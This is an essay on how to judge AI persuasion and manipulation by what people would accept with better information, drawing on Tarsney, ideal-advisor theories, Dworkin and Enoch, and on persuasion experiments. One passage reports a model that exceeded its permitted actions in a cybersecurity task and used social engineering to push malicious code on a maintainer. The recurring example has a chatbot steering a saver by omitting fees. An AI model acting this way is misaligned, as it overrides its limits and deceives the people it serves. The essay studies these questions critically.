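# Judging AI persuasion by what people would accept under better conditions

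## What is manipulation, and why judge it by what a person would accept?

Manipulation is a way of influencing what people believe or do that is neither honest argument nor outright force. Philosophers paid it little attention until fairly recently, and they still disagree about what counts as manipulation. The question now matters in practice because chatbots give advice, sell products and argue about politics. One proposal judges a statement by its effect on the listener, rather than by the speaker's motives or whether the words are literally true. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, calls an AI statement manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse if they had all the relevant information and enough time to think.

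That is one example of a hypothetical-endorsement test, which judges an influence by what its target would accept under improved conditions. A statement's addressee is the person whose beliefs or choices it may change. Moral philosophy has two older views that are similar to these tests. Some theorists hold that a person should do what a better-informed version of herself would advise. Others hold that treating someone in a certain way can be permissible because she would have agreed to it if asked.

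### Persuasion, deception, manipulation and coercion

Suppose a man wants his elderly father to stop driving. He persuades his father if he goes through the optician's report with him and lets him decide. He deceives his father if he says the licence has expired when he knows it hasn't. He manipulates his father if he sighs and sulks through every visit until the old man feels too guilty to pick up the keys. He coerces his father if he threatens to keep the grandchildren away for good unless the old man stops driving.

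Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, starts from the traditional definition of deception as intentionally causing someone to have a belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Coercion makes the consequences of refusal so bad that nobody could reasonably expect the target to refuse. Manipulation covers much of what falls between these, and is hardest to distinguish from deception. The sulking son hides nothing, so manipulation need not involve deception. Cohen (2020), in *Manipulation and Deception*, argues that some manipulation causes false beliefs without being deception. If so, we can't distinguish the two by whether they work through false beliefs. Tarsney avoids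 the problem by classifying effects rather than techniques, calling a statement deceptive if it misdirects beliefs and manipulative if it misdirects choices, so a single statement can be both.

### Three accounts, and the trouble with intentions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most definitions of manipulation into three rough families. In the first, manipulation bypasses the target's reason. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest example, if it worked the way people imagine. Taken strictly, though, this definition excludes nearly all everyday manipulation. Sulking, for instance, works only if the target notices it and thinks about it. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offer a popular variant, which defines manipulation as hidden influence. That fits many tricks of framing and layout but not nagging, which is hard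 to miss. A broader version that counts any non-rational influence would include a gruesome film about texting while driving, which few people would call manipulation.

A second group of philosophers treats manipulation as trickery. The manipulator gets the target to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, misplaced guilt, or a fixation on something that hardly matters. Iago's treatment of Othello is the standard literary example. The account does not cover nagging or peer pressure well, since neither has to involve fooling anyone. Its defenders also disagree about what counts as faulty. Claudia Mills holds that the manipulator offers reasons he knows to be bad, while Jason Hanna holds that the reasons or states of mind must in fact be bad, whatever the manipulator thinks of them.

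The third account is about pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if the patient does not take a drug. The patient feels intimidated and takes it. The doctor did not coerce her, because she could have refused, but he did not convince her either. Most writers who discuss such cases claim only that pressure is one way to manipulate. Several say that manipulation is either trickery or pressure, which covers more of the examples but leaves unclear what the two have in common.

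Many of these definitions assume that manipulators act with some intention. Marcia Baron has pointed out that an apology such as "I'm sorry I manipulated you, I didn't mean to" sounds strange. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, distinguish two requirements that might explain this. The weaker one is that a manipulator must be able to form intentions. The stronger one is that it must have a particular intention, for instance to make the victim believe or feel something she shouldn't. If software can't form intentions, it meets neither requirement, and any manipulation must be done by the people who built or used it.

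Sometimes nobody intends the manipulation. An algorithm that tests many versions of a web page and keeps whichever sells most may settle on one that would count as manipulative if a designer had chosen it on purpose. A political campaign may send out thousands of AI-written texts without anyone on the staff knowing that some are misleading. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a model that, while working on a cybersecurity challenge, went beyond its permitted actions and used social engineering to try to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. According to *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025), unintended manipulation of this general kind may be a much greater threat than deliberate manipulation with AI.

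One could reply that these cases are not manipulation, or that carelessness about how an influence works is enough for it. Tarsney drops the requirement about mental states altogether. He argues that a system that can talk consumers into buying a harmful product is dangerous whatever is going on inside it. Thormann objects that behavioural definitions do not reliably separate deception from mere error. That is a serious defect if the aim is to assign blame or to find out what a system is trying to do, but it matters much less if the aim is to protect the person being addressed, who is equally misled in both cases.

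### Maya's savings

In an invented example, Maya has $40,000 in an index fund, which holds the shares in a market index. She asks a chatbot whether she should move the money to a managed fund, where professionals choose the shares. The chatbot answers that the managed fund won an industry award last year, that an experienced team runs it, and that many savers like to have someone watching the market for them. All of this is true, but the chatbot leaves out the fees, which are 1.1% of her savings each year in the managed fund and 0.1% in the index fund. If both funds grow by 6% a year before fees, and the fees are subtracted from that rate, then after twenty years she would have about $126,000 in the index fund and about $104,000 in the managed fund. Maya moves her money to the managed fund.

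A sentence-by-sentence truth check would find nothing wrong with the reply, because it would not catch omissions. Tarsney gives a close parallel in which a car maker advertises its safety award without mentioning that a rival won one from a more credible body. True statements can mislead in other ways too. A politician who plans to raise everyone's taxes can say that "some people may have to pay higher taxes". Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, imagines a doctor who wants a very old patient to give up an expensive treatment. The doctor truthfully tells her that 10% of patients do not survive it, rather than that 90% do, and she turns it down. Gorin argues that a person can manipulate even when using only good reasons and sound arguments.

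Owain Evans and colleagues, in a proposal that Tarsney discusses, suggest that users of a truthful system could ask it whether they would change their minds after a day of independent research. If Maya asked this, the answer might well reveal the fees. But she may not think to ask, and a capable system might steer users away from the right question. People who receive an advertisement or a campaign text often have no chance to ask anything.

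Under a hypothetical-endorsement test, the verdict depends instead on what Maya would choose if she saw both fee schedules and the twenty-year sums and had a weekend to think. If she would stay with the index fund, the reply fails because it led her away from the choice she would endorse. But she might still want to move, perhaps because she knows that she sells in a panic whenever markets fall and would happily pay 1% a year for someone to stop her. In that case the reply passes despite its omission, so the verdict depends on facts about Maya that nobody can learn from the text alone.

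Tarsney objects that judging persuasion by whether its results are good for people would allow, and might even require, misleading them for their own benefit. A system that aims at justified beliefs could hide evidence of vaccine side effects so that people reach the justified conclusion that vaccines are generally safe. In Maya's case, such a standard would count the reply as bad advice because the managed fund will probably leave her poorer, regardless of what she would accept. But a chatbot could also meet that standard by inventing horror stories about managed funds to keep her money where it is. Separating benevolent deception from other deception would require contested judgments about what is rational and what is good, and in practice a developer or regulator would make them. Judging the reply by what Maya would endorse if she knew more and had time to think also offers a way to resolve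 the trickery theorists' dispute about whose standard of fault should count, because it uses hers.

The test described so far is an outcome test, as is Tarsney's. It depends on whether the addressee would endorse the belief or choice the statement leads her to. A method test depends on whether the way the statement influenced her was acceptable, or would be acceptable to her, and it counts as a hypothetical-endorsement test only if her own acceptance settles the matter. The two tests can give different results. In an example from the *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry, a woman has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. She would presumably endorse the outcome, but it would have been better if the friend had found another way. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) calls what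 an outcome test misses here "process harm", and ascribes a high level of it to all deception, on the ground that deception gets around a person's rational decision-making. An acceptable method can also lead to an outcome the person wouldn't endorse, as when an adviser sets out the fees clearly and fairly but Maya misplaces a decimal point and chooses the fund she would have rejected.

The evidence needed also depends on what the verdict is for. The test could be a correct definition of manipulation even if nobody could ever find out whether Maya's reply meets it. A company comparing two chatbots only needs to know which one misleads customers more often, and it could estimate that by showing a sample of customers the fees and letting them choose again. Judging the one reply Maya received requires knowing something about Maya herself, so the company's evidence may be nearly useless for that.

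### How persuasive AI systems are

These questions are urgent because chatbots are now more persuasive in text conversations than the best people researchers have tested against them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the experiments on attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with either an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The AI systems moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers did, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers and 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, although the debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and stood to win cash prizes. After two coaching sessions with the AI system that had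 beaten them, the debaters still trailed by 4.1 points.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come mostly from how much information they gave. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the debaters' message length and typing speed, the number fell to about 12, and their lead over the coached debaters vanished. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were false.

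A good truth check would therefore catch some of the problems, but not a system that picks 37 true claims out of several hundred because they all support the same side, which is Maya's problem on a larger scale. A change of opinion is not evidence of manipulation by itself. Some participants may have learned something and moved to a view they would keep after a week in the library, and Hackenburg and colleagues allow that AI persuasion could leave citizens better informed. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the team contacted again five to ten months later.

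There is less evidence of strong AI persuasion outside such studies. American campaigns have begun to experiment with AI texting, sometimes to persuade voters (CBS News, *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, 2026), but Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for signs of superhuman persuasion in the real world and found none. The best test so far is a field experiment by Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, which randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks with the stealth chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations,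 while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no policy question, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot cannot force anyone to sit through an argument. That is reassuring about politics, which may seldom come up when people use a chatbot for other things, but less so about Maya, who raised the subject herself and wanted an answer. The experiment closest to her situation is about shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either a search engine or a chatbot. Without telling them, the researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored products to promote. They report that persuasion by the chatbot nearly tripled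 the rate at which people chose a sponsored book.

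## What do ideal-advisor theories say, and which of their problems carry over?

Philosophers developed ideal-advisor theories to explain what makes something good for a person or gives her a reason to do it, not to judge persuasion. Many of them appeal to what she would want if she were well informed, rather than to what she actually wants, because people often want things they misunderstand. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. People also lack desires for things they would love, as someone who has never tasted pineapple might. A person's ideal advisor is the well-informed version of her, who says what she should do in her actual situation.

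Each person needs her own ideal advisor because, as Kauppinen notes in *Fittingness and Idealization*, something can be desirable for one person and not for another. By contrast, everyone can consult the same ideal observer, an imaginary judge whom Adam Smith and later Roderick Firth used to explain moral judgments, because the observer knows all the non-moral facts and has no stake in the matter.

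### From Sidgwick to Railton

John Stuart Mill held that the better of two pleasures is the one that people who know both prefer. Henry Sidgwick went further, writing in a passage Sobel quotes that if we define a person's good by her desires, we should use the desires she would have with "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting each thing would be like. The forecast has to be emotional because a person can know that a job involves a hundred nights a year in hotels without knowing how the sixtieth will feel.

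Richard Brandt turned the forecast into something closer to a procedure. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, he called a desire rational if the person would still have it after taking in, as vividly as possible, all the relevant information she could find. A smoker's craving would not be rational if it disappeared once he had thought hard and often enough about emphysema. Brandt's person knows less than Sidgwick's because she needs only the information available to her, but she still has to take it in perfectly.

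In 1986 Peter Railton described Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk, which is hard to digest, would make him worse. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with complete knowledge of his own body, mind and circumstances. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so on Railton's account clear fluids are good for Lonnie, even though he has no wish for them. The account relies on what Lonnie-Plus would want if he were about to take Lonnie's place, not on what he would like to drink himself.

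### Taking advice or following an example

Michael Smith (1995), in *Internal Reasons*, separated these two ways of using an ideal self, and Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, retells his example. A squash player has just lost badly, feels humiliated, and is furious enough to want to hit her opponent in the face with her racquet. A fully rational version of her would walk over and shake hands. If the real player tried to follow that example, she would be unable to stop herself from hitting her opponent. As an adviser, the fully rational version would know this and tell her to leave the court and calm down.

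Copying what a fully informed self would do also gives the wrong answer about learning. Someone who lacks information often has a good reason to look for it, but a fully informed version of her has nothing left to look up. Suppose a chatbot persuaded Maya, the saver in the earlier example, to compare fees before moving her money. Her fully informed self would already know the fees and have no reason to compare them, so a test based on what that self would do would count good advice against the chatbot. Her informed self might also choose a different fund for herself than she would recommend to Maya. Because she understood markets thoroughly, she might not panic when they fell, and would keep her own money in the index fund. But if she knew that Maya would panic and sell, she might advise Maya to pay a manager to prevent that.

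An advisor has to take some of the person's desires as given, but not all of them. In an example from Bernard Williams, a man wants to drink from a glass that he thinks contains gin but that actually contains petrol. Tubert proposes keeping desires that don't depend on other desires, such as the man's wish for a gin and tonic, and dropping any that depend on them through a mistake, such as his wish to drink from this glass. Maya would keep her wish for a comfortable retirement, but she would lose her wish for the managed fund if she had it only because she didn't know the fees.

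Critics of the advice model object that a reason must be able to move the person who has it, and that advice from someone so different from her might not move her. Tubert answers that a good advisor already allows for what the person is capable of. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, sets a stricter limit: a fully informed self can reasonably want the actual person to want something only if it could give her the information she would need to want it rationally. This ties the ideal advisor's advice more closely to what a real person could learn.

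### Can one advisor know what every life is like?

Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) argues that the full-information approach is unworkable. Most of the problems come from the emotional half of Sidgwick's forecast. An advisor who compares two lives needs to know what it would be like to live each of them. She can't learn all of that from descriptions, because some of it can be learned only by experience, so she would have to live both lives herself. The blogger gwern reconstructs the argument in *Against utilitarianism* and distinguishes a serial version of this requirement from an amnesia version.

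In the serial version, the advisor lives one life after another and remembers them all. Sobel objects that an advisor who remembers several first kisses can no longer find out what another would be like for someone who has never kissed anyone. In the amnesia version, she forgets each life before she starts the next. Each first kiss is then new to her, but she judges the lives at different times and with different information. Her judgments may conflict, and nobody has explained how to weigh them against each other. Sobel also suggests that an advisor who knew everything might go mad, or might find the person she was advising so pathetic that she wished that person dead.

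Connie Rosati made a related argument in 1995, which Norlin (1995) reviews. Unlike choosing an ice cream flavour, choosing between a life spent attending to other people's feelings and one spent stubbornly ignoring them means deciding which of your sensibilities to develop and which to suppress. Fully appreciating either life takes a certain sort of person, so an advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality left on which to base a preference. Rosati also argues that even if the advisor did prefer one life, the actual person might not care. Norlin compares this person to someone who hates chocolate, who needn't order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of himself wants him to.

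One reply is that the advisor doesn't have to be perfect. Norlin says Rosati shows only that an ideal advisor is very hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. In one of several replies that gwern collects, Stephen Campbell suggests comparing lives two at a time and accepting a ranking that is accurate without being precise, as people do with ice cream. Anton Tupa denies that the advisor has to adopt the viewpoint of a life to judge it. On whether the actual person should care about the advisor's views, Beaulieu (1997) argues that the person's ideals about who to be are among her motivations, so an advisor who starts from those motivations will take the ideals into account.

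These replies succeed if the advisor only provides evidence about what is good for a person. They are weaker against Sobel's target, the view that the advisor's preferences make something good for that person. A rough ranking can be approximately right only if there is a correct ranking for it to approximate, and on that view nothing besides the advisor's preferences could supply one. Tupa's reply is also hard to accept for a life with chronic pain, because what such a life feels like seems to be most of what matters about it.

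### How the facts look

Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, criticized Brandt's requirement of ideal vividness. Facts affect what people want only when they are presented in some form, such as words, numbers or images, and different forms of the same fact can lead the same person to want different things. Gorin's doctor, for instance, put his patient off a treatment by quoting the death rate instead of the survival rate. If she would have accepted the treatment after hearing the survival rate, asking what she would want if she knew the facts does not help, because she would have known them either way. Brandt also cannot choose the form that produces the rational desire, because on his theory the rational desire is the one that survives exposure to the facts.

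We could give her both figures, let her see that they describe the same risk, and use her preference if she then has a clear one. This works for percentages, but it is harder to apply to a table of survival rates and a film of a patient on a ventilator, because they contain different information. For these, we could require that a presentation give her an accurate idea of what each option would be like, a standard Sobel proposes for another purpose in his later paper. A film that showed only the worst cases would fail because it would mislead her about how likely they are. But several presentations might meet the standard and still leave her wanting different things, in which case there is probably no single answer to what she would want if she knew the facts.

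### When reasonable idealisations disagree

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, worries about how to choose between procedures for improving a person. The person could think alone for a year, or ten copies of her could argue for a thousand years. The order of her experiences might matter too. Someone who reads the Stoics before meeting any libertarians may end up with different values from someone who does the reverse, though neither has made a mistake. At the extreme, Carlsmith imagines a version of himself, with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to create intricate patterns of ricocheting light rather than a field of happy puppies and can't explain why in terms Carlsmith would understand. It isn't obvious that Carlsmith should defer to this version of himself.

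One of his examples, which bears directly on manipulation, is a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. She will think she has learned something true from it about how to live if she reads it, but will think of it as brainwashing if she doesn't. Full information seems to include the novel, but it doesn't settle which of these views is right.

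Carlsmith considers letting the person choose the procedure. If the choice depends on her actual preferences, those may conflict, and she can't be wrong about them. If it depends on her improved preferences, the account is circular, because identifying those preferences already requires a procedure. Her approval of a procedure after going through it isn't enough, since successful brainwashing would also pass that test.

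Carlsmith's own reply is probably the best one: hope that most idealisation procedures agree, and tolerate some vagueness where they don't. Hardly any plausible ideal version of him would devote itself to eating bricks, so it would be a mistake for him to do so now, whichever version has the most authority. A commenter on gwern's page adds that if some well-informed selves would recommend one life and others another, the two lives may simply be incomparable. A theory can leave such cases open, just as a definition of baldness can leave some heads undecided. Carlsmith ends up treating idealised selves as advisors he is free to ignore. He thinks people sometimes have to decide what to value because there is no answer to discover.

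### Why idealise at all?

David Enoch's 2005 article *Why Idealize?* raises an objection that would apply even if all the procedures agreed. Subjectivists, who include most defenders of ideal advisors, think that a person's desires make things good for her rather than detect what is already good. Enoch asks why, in that case, anyone should improve the desires first. A new battery makes a watch a better guide to the time because the time does not depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, every reading would be correct and there would be no reason to change the battery. If subjectivists improve the desires because actual desires give absurd results, they seem to be choosing the improvements to match answers they got from somewhere else.

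Sobel replies that the thing to get right is a plain fact about what the option would be like. Someone who wants to find out which ice cream she likes best might clean her palate between flavours, taste them all when equally hungry and vary the order in case toothpaste spoils the first. These precautions make sense even if nobody knows her favourite beforehand, and the testers could even work blind. Similarly, the woman who longs to marry her sweetheart wants the marriage she falsely imagines and, in a sense, not the one she would get. Accurate information turns her desire into a desire for the marriage as it would really be.

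This is a good reply for theories of well-being, though Enoch published a rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Kauppinen thinks the reply explains at best one aspect of such theories and cannot extend to moral or aesthetic value. He offers a more practical reason to idealise. People who act on their immediate reactions end up with broken marriages, bad health and garish wallpaper, which they would rather avoid, so they learn to trust reactions formed in conditions that prevent such trouble. Neither reply removes Carlsmith's difficulty. With better information, the woman can learn what the marriage would be like, but she may still not know how to choose between two things she wants for their own sake.

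### What carries over to manipulation

These theories of a person's good don't by themselves define manipulation, because someone can lead a person to a bad choice without manipulating her. Suppose an honest adviser researches a fund carefully and recommends it to Maya, and nobody has yet discovered that its manager is embezzling. A fully informed Maya would stay away from the fund. If the test required full information, the adviser's recommendation would count as manipulative, which few people would accept. So a test of manipulation should use only information that people could actually find, whether or not full information is possible. Don Loeb objected to a similar limit in theories of well-being because it would make a person's good depend on the science of her day, but that kind of dependence seems right for manipulation.

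The same limit removes most of the difficulty that Sobel and Rosati raised. Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to an advisor who knows everything about her options. Rosati also describes "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Mark Murphy, whom gwern quotes, suggests that a theory with a more modest information condition might avoid both critics' objections. Tarsney's conditions are modest in this way, requiring only public information and adequate time to think. Under them, Maya can compare two fee schedules without first experiencing the retirement each would lead to.

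Some of the problem remains if a chatbot encourages someone to have a first child or enter a convent. She can't fully learn from reading what that would be like, and the choice may change what she cares about. The test can still give an answer, because she would presumably decide one way or the other after reading what is available. But it is less clear why that decision should have much authority over the one she actually made.

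Velleman's objection applies to a modest test as much as to a demanding one. Maya could see the difference in fees as one percentage point a year or as about $22,000 over twenty years. If she would move her money after seeing the first figure but not the second, then whether the chatbot's reply passes depends on which one she sees. Anyone who runs the test therefore has to choose a format and defend it.

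Carlsmith's problem is smaller here, but it remains. A weekend's thought can't change Maya as much as a thousand years could, and every reasonable version of that weekend would include learning about the fees. But she might spend it alone with a spreadsheet, or with a brother-in-law who sells managed funds. If he changes her mind, he may have informed her or manipulated her. Someone who offers the test as a definition of manipulation can't add that nobody may manipulate her while she deliberates, because that would make the definition circular. This matters less to a company that only wants to know which of two chatbots misleads more customers. It can give all the customers the same briefing without defining manipulation, as long as people agree that the briefing is fair.

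Enoch's question is easier to answer for manipulation than for well-being. Facts about fees or vaccines do not depend on what someone believes, so better information makes her beliefs about them more likely to be true. Choices are more difficult, but we still shouldn't rely on what the person actually accepts, because a successful manipulator has already obtained her acceptance. Maya, for example, is happy with the managed fund on the day she moves her money. But this reason alone supports only removing the chatbot's influence, which would return her to her baseline, meaning what she would have chosen without its reply. It doesn't support adding facts that she would never have come across. To justify adding them, a defender of the test needs something like Sobel's idea that if Maya chooses the fund without knowing its fees, she has not really chosen the fund she is getting.

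## When does hypothetical consent justify an influence?

An ideal advisor could work out which fund is best for Maya, but that would not give anyone permission to steer her into it. Permission usually comes from consent. A chatbot might lead her, without asking, to a choice she would have agreed to after a weekend's thought. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known reason to doubt that this hypothetical consent removes her grounds for complaint.

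### The painting and the patient

Dworkin was criticising John Rawls, who defended two principles of justice by arguing that people would choose them if they did not know their own talents, tastes or ambitions. Dworkin argues in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". In his example, the owner of a painting doesn't know its value on Monday and would sell it for $100. On Tuesday he discovers that it is valuable. A court can't fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed on Monday.

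The problem remains even if we ask, as a hypothetical-endorsement test does, about someone who knows more than the Monday owner did. Suppose an owner turns down $100 for a cheap copy because he thinks it is an original. He would sell if he knew the truth, but a buyer who leaves $100 and takes the picture has still stolen it.

Another of Dworkin's examples suggests that people still appeal to hypothetical agreement because it draws attention to how fair a solution is. Two poker players find in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in, but the other refuses because he knows he is about to win. The first player might naturally reply that the other would have agreed to throw it in if asked before the game. Dworkin thinks this reply has force only because throwing the hand in is fair. If the player would have agreed only because he was desperate for a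 game, his hypothetical agreement would not be a reason to throw the hand in.

Dworkin makes an exception for a doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding. If the man would have consented to a transfusion, that helps to justify giving him one, even if he later condemns the doctor after a religious conversion. The transfusion matched what he wanted at the time and in those circumstances, so he lost nothing when the doctor went ahead without asking.

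Unlike this patient, Maya is awake. The doctor has to guess what his patient would say, but the chatbot could have shown Maya the fees and let her decide.

### What hypothetical consent can protect

In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) tries to explain why hypothetical consent seems to matter for the patient but not in many other cases. He begins with the worry behind the poker example. Suppose a doctor may treat an unconscious woman because she would have consented, and she would have consented because she wants to live and cares about her family. Those facts then seem to justify the treatment, with her hypothetical consent adding nothing.

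Enoch answers with an analogy from chemistry. Different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. If all of them would have the same biological effect, solubility explains the effect better than any one structure does. Similarly, the woman might have consented because she feared death, because she always obeys doctors or because she wanted to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may go ahead in all these cases, and only when she would have consented, then what matters is that she would have consented, whatever her reason.

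Enoch thinks this reply may work if we ask what someone would accept if conscious or well informed. It may fail if we ask what she would accept if rational, because we are then already judging her reasons. That favours tests like Tarsney's, whose conditions are information and time to think.

Enoch compares two unconscious patients to find out what hypothetical consent protects. Both would refuse a transfusion if they were awake, one because he is a Christian Scientist with a deep religious commitment against it, and the other because he is terrified of needles. Enoch thinks the doctor may treat the man who fears needles, but that treating the Christian Scientist is at least more troubling.

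The difference does not depend on how they would feel afterwards. The anxious man may well be glad to have had the transfusion, and Enoch says the Christian Scientist could be glad too, perhaps because her religion forbids accepting a transfusion but does not regard having had one as bad. He still sees a difference. Retrospective consent is an even weaker guide to persuasion, since a chatbot that talked Maya into the fund could also talk her into being pleased about it.

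According to Enoch, the answer depends on how the refusal fits into the rest of the person's life. The anxious man may regard his fear as something that merely happens to him and wish to be rid of it, while the Christian Scientist identifies with her faith and wants it to guide what she does. Enoch calls the value of living by such deep commitments nonalienation, and hypothetical consent can help protect it.

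Enoch distinguishes this from sovereignty, a person's right to have the final say. His daughter sometimes refuses to pass him the salt because she worries about his health. No deep commitment of his is at stake, but if he insists, it is his decision, even though he would have decided differently under other conditions. For the same reason, he thinks that hypothetical consent can't make up for a refusal of sex, and that a dictatorship remains a dictatorship even if its laws suit everyone's deepest commitments.

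Enoch allows that hypothetical consent may make an action less wrong even when it doesn't make the action permissible. If Maya would have chosen the managed fund anyway, the chatbot that hid the fund's fees wronged her less than if it had led her away from the fund she wanted.

Hiding the fees does not obviously violate either of Enoch's two values in that case, since the fund suits Maya and she chose it herself. A later paper by Enoch, *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* (2024), helps to explain what is missing. It concerns nudges, which arrange a choice in ways that predictably affect what people do without removing options or making them much harder or more expensive to choose. Enoch imagines that he keeps kosher but is tempted by bacon, and that a cafeteria owner helps him by putting the bacon away from eye level. He can still take it, and leaving it fits his commitments. But he leaves it partly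 because of where the owner put it, so he resembles a skilled archer who hits the target by a fluke. Full autonomy requires that a person's life fits her commitments because of her own decisions.

Telling Enoch that a dish contains bacon would be different, because he could use that fact in his own reasoning. Maya needed similar help. She ended up with a fund that suits her, but she never weighed its cost against her habit of selling in a panic.

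Enoch also thinks the owner's intention matters. If the bacon is out of the way by accident, it affects customers in the same way but usually reduces their autonomy less. This fits poorly with Tarsney's decision to ignore mental states, though Enoch allows that nudges can come from a social structure rather than anyone's plan.

### Consent to the method

A method test is about whether people would accept the influence itself. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, argues that we should influence people only with their consent, or at least in ways we expect they would consent to. In his example, Anna is trying to persuade Bob of her strong pro-choice view. She deliberately leaves out some true facts about fetal development that would make him wary of it, because she thinks they would mislead him. Everything she tells him is true, and she sincerely believes her conclusion.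 But Bob presumably wants to judge the question on all the evidence he considers relevant, and would not agree to let Anna filter it. Her strategy fails what Breakey calls a "sunlight test", because it works only if Bob doesn't understand what she is doing.

Some one-sided arguments pass the test of hypothetical consent. Jurors know that the rules keep certain evidence from them, and customers expect a salesman to praise his product, so they can allow for what is missing. If Maya had knowingly consulted a fund company's sales assistant, she would have had less to complain about. But Breakey requires the listener to have a compelling reason to expect one-sidedness. A speaker who thinks of herself as an advocate can still manipulate someone who believes she is impartial, and many people probably believe a general-purpose chatbot is impartial.

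John Christman's theory of autonomy offers a more personal test. *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 1993) quotes an early version. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she paid attention to how it was developing and did not resist, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention. Her lack of resistance must not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational. If Maya had watched the chatbot leave out the fees, she would probably have objected, so her desire for the managed fund would fail the test.

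Christman later changed the question. *Autonomous by default* (Quante, 2012) describes the version in Christman's 2009 book, which tests a person's basic values and commitments. The person imagines reflecting at length on one of her values, knowing how she came to have it. The value fails the test if she would feel alienated from it, meaning that she would feel and judge that it has no place in an acceptable story of her life. This is partly an outcome test, because she can dislike how she acquired a value and still want to keep it. A man who became a doctor because his parents made him feel guilty may resent what they did and still love medicine. If we stretched the test to cover Maya's choice of fund, the choice could pass even if she were angry about the omission.

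Quante finds "alienation" ambiguous. If only deep alienation counts, Christman's test is too weak, because only people who can hardly present a settled sense of themselves to others would fail it. If milder alienation counts too, hardly anyone passes, since most people are at odds with parts of themselves. Quante also reads the test as allowing an onlooker to reflect on the person's behalf, but a review of Christman's *The Politics of Persons* objects that autonomy seems to need at least some actual reflection. Christman also has to exclude factors that distort reflection, and if manipulation is one of them, his test can't also define manipulation.

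A third approach is to ask whether the influencer could defend the method in public. In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein take this publicity principle from Rawls. Under the principle, a government may not choose a policy that it would be unable or unwilling to defend openly to its citizens. They argue that exposure would be embarrassing and, more importantly, that a government that hides its methods treats citizens as tools.

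Hansen and Jespersen (2013) argue in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* that the principle is not enough to prevent manipulation, and that a nudge's transparency also matters. A company could follow the principle by announcing on its website that its chatbot leaves out fees to keep answers short, and by defending the policy to any journalist who asked. Maya, who never visits the website, still wouldn't know that the chatbot leaves out fees.

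### Would she object if she knew?

These approaches suggest asking of any influence whether the person would object if someone told her how it works. This differs from asking whether the influence would still work if she knew. A surprise party works only if the guest doesn't know about it, but most guests don't mind the secrecy. The elderly father in the earlier example may see why his son is sulking, object strongly, and hand over the car keys anyway.

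As a definition of manipulation, the question depends too much on what a particular person happens to mind. Maya might object to a fair comparison of the two funds because she learned that the company had tested several friendly greetings. Someone who thinks she is hopeless with money might not object even if a chatbot hid the fees from her. Counting only reasonable objections would require us to know already which methods people can reasonably object to, which is most of what we wanted to learn from the test.

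Enoch's point about solubility doesn't help much here. The doctor doesn't need to care why his patient would have agreed, but we do care why Maya would object. As in the poker game, the reason matters most. Her objection is serious if the chatbot hid something she needed, and trivial if she disliked its greeting.

So her objection is better treated as a warning sign. It is useful because people usually object to a tactic for a reason, and a developer can tell some users how the tactic works and then look for that reason. Enoch's argument supports one exception. Suppose a recovering gambler has sworn off anything that makes investing feel like a game. If she would object to an app that celebrates each trade with confetti, her objection matters even if the confetti is harmless to everyone else, because it comes from a deep commitment.

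### Four versions of Maya's case

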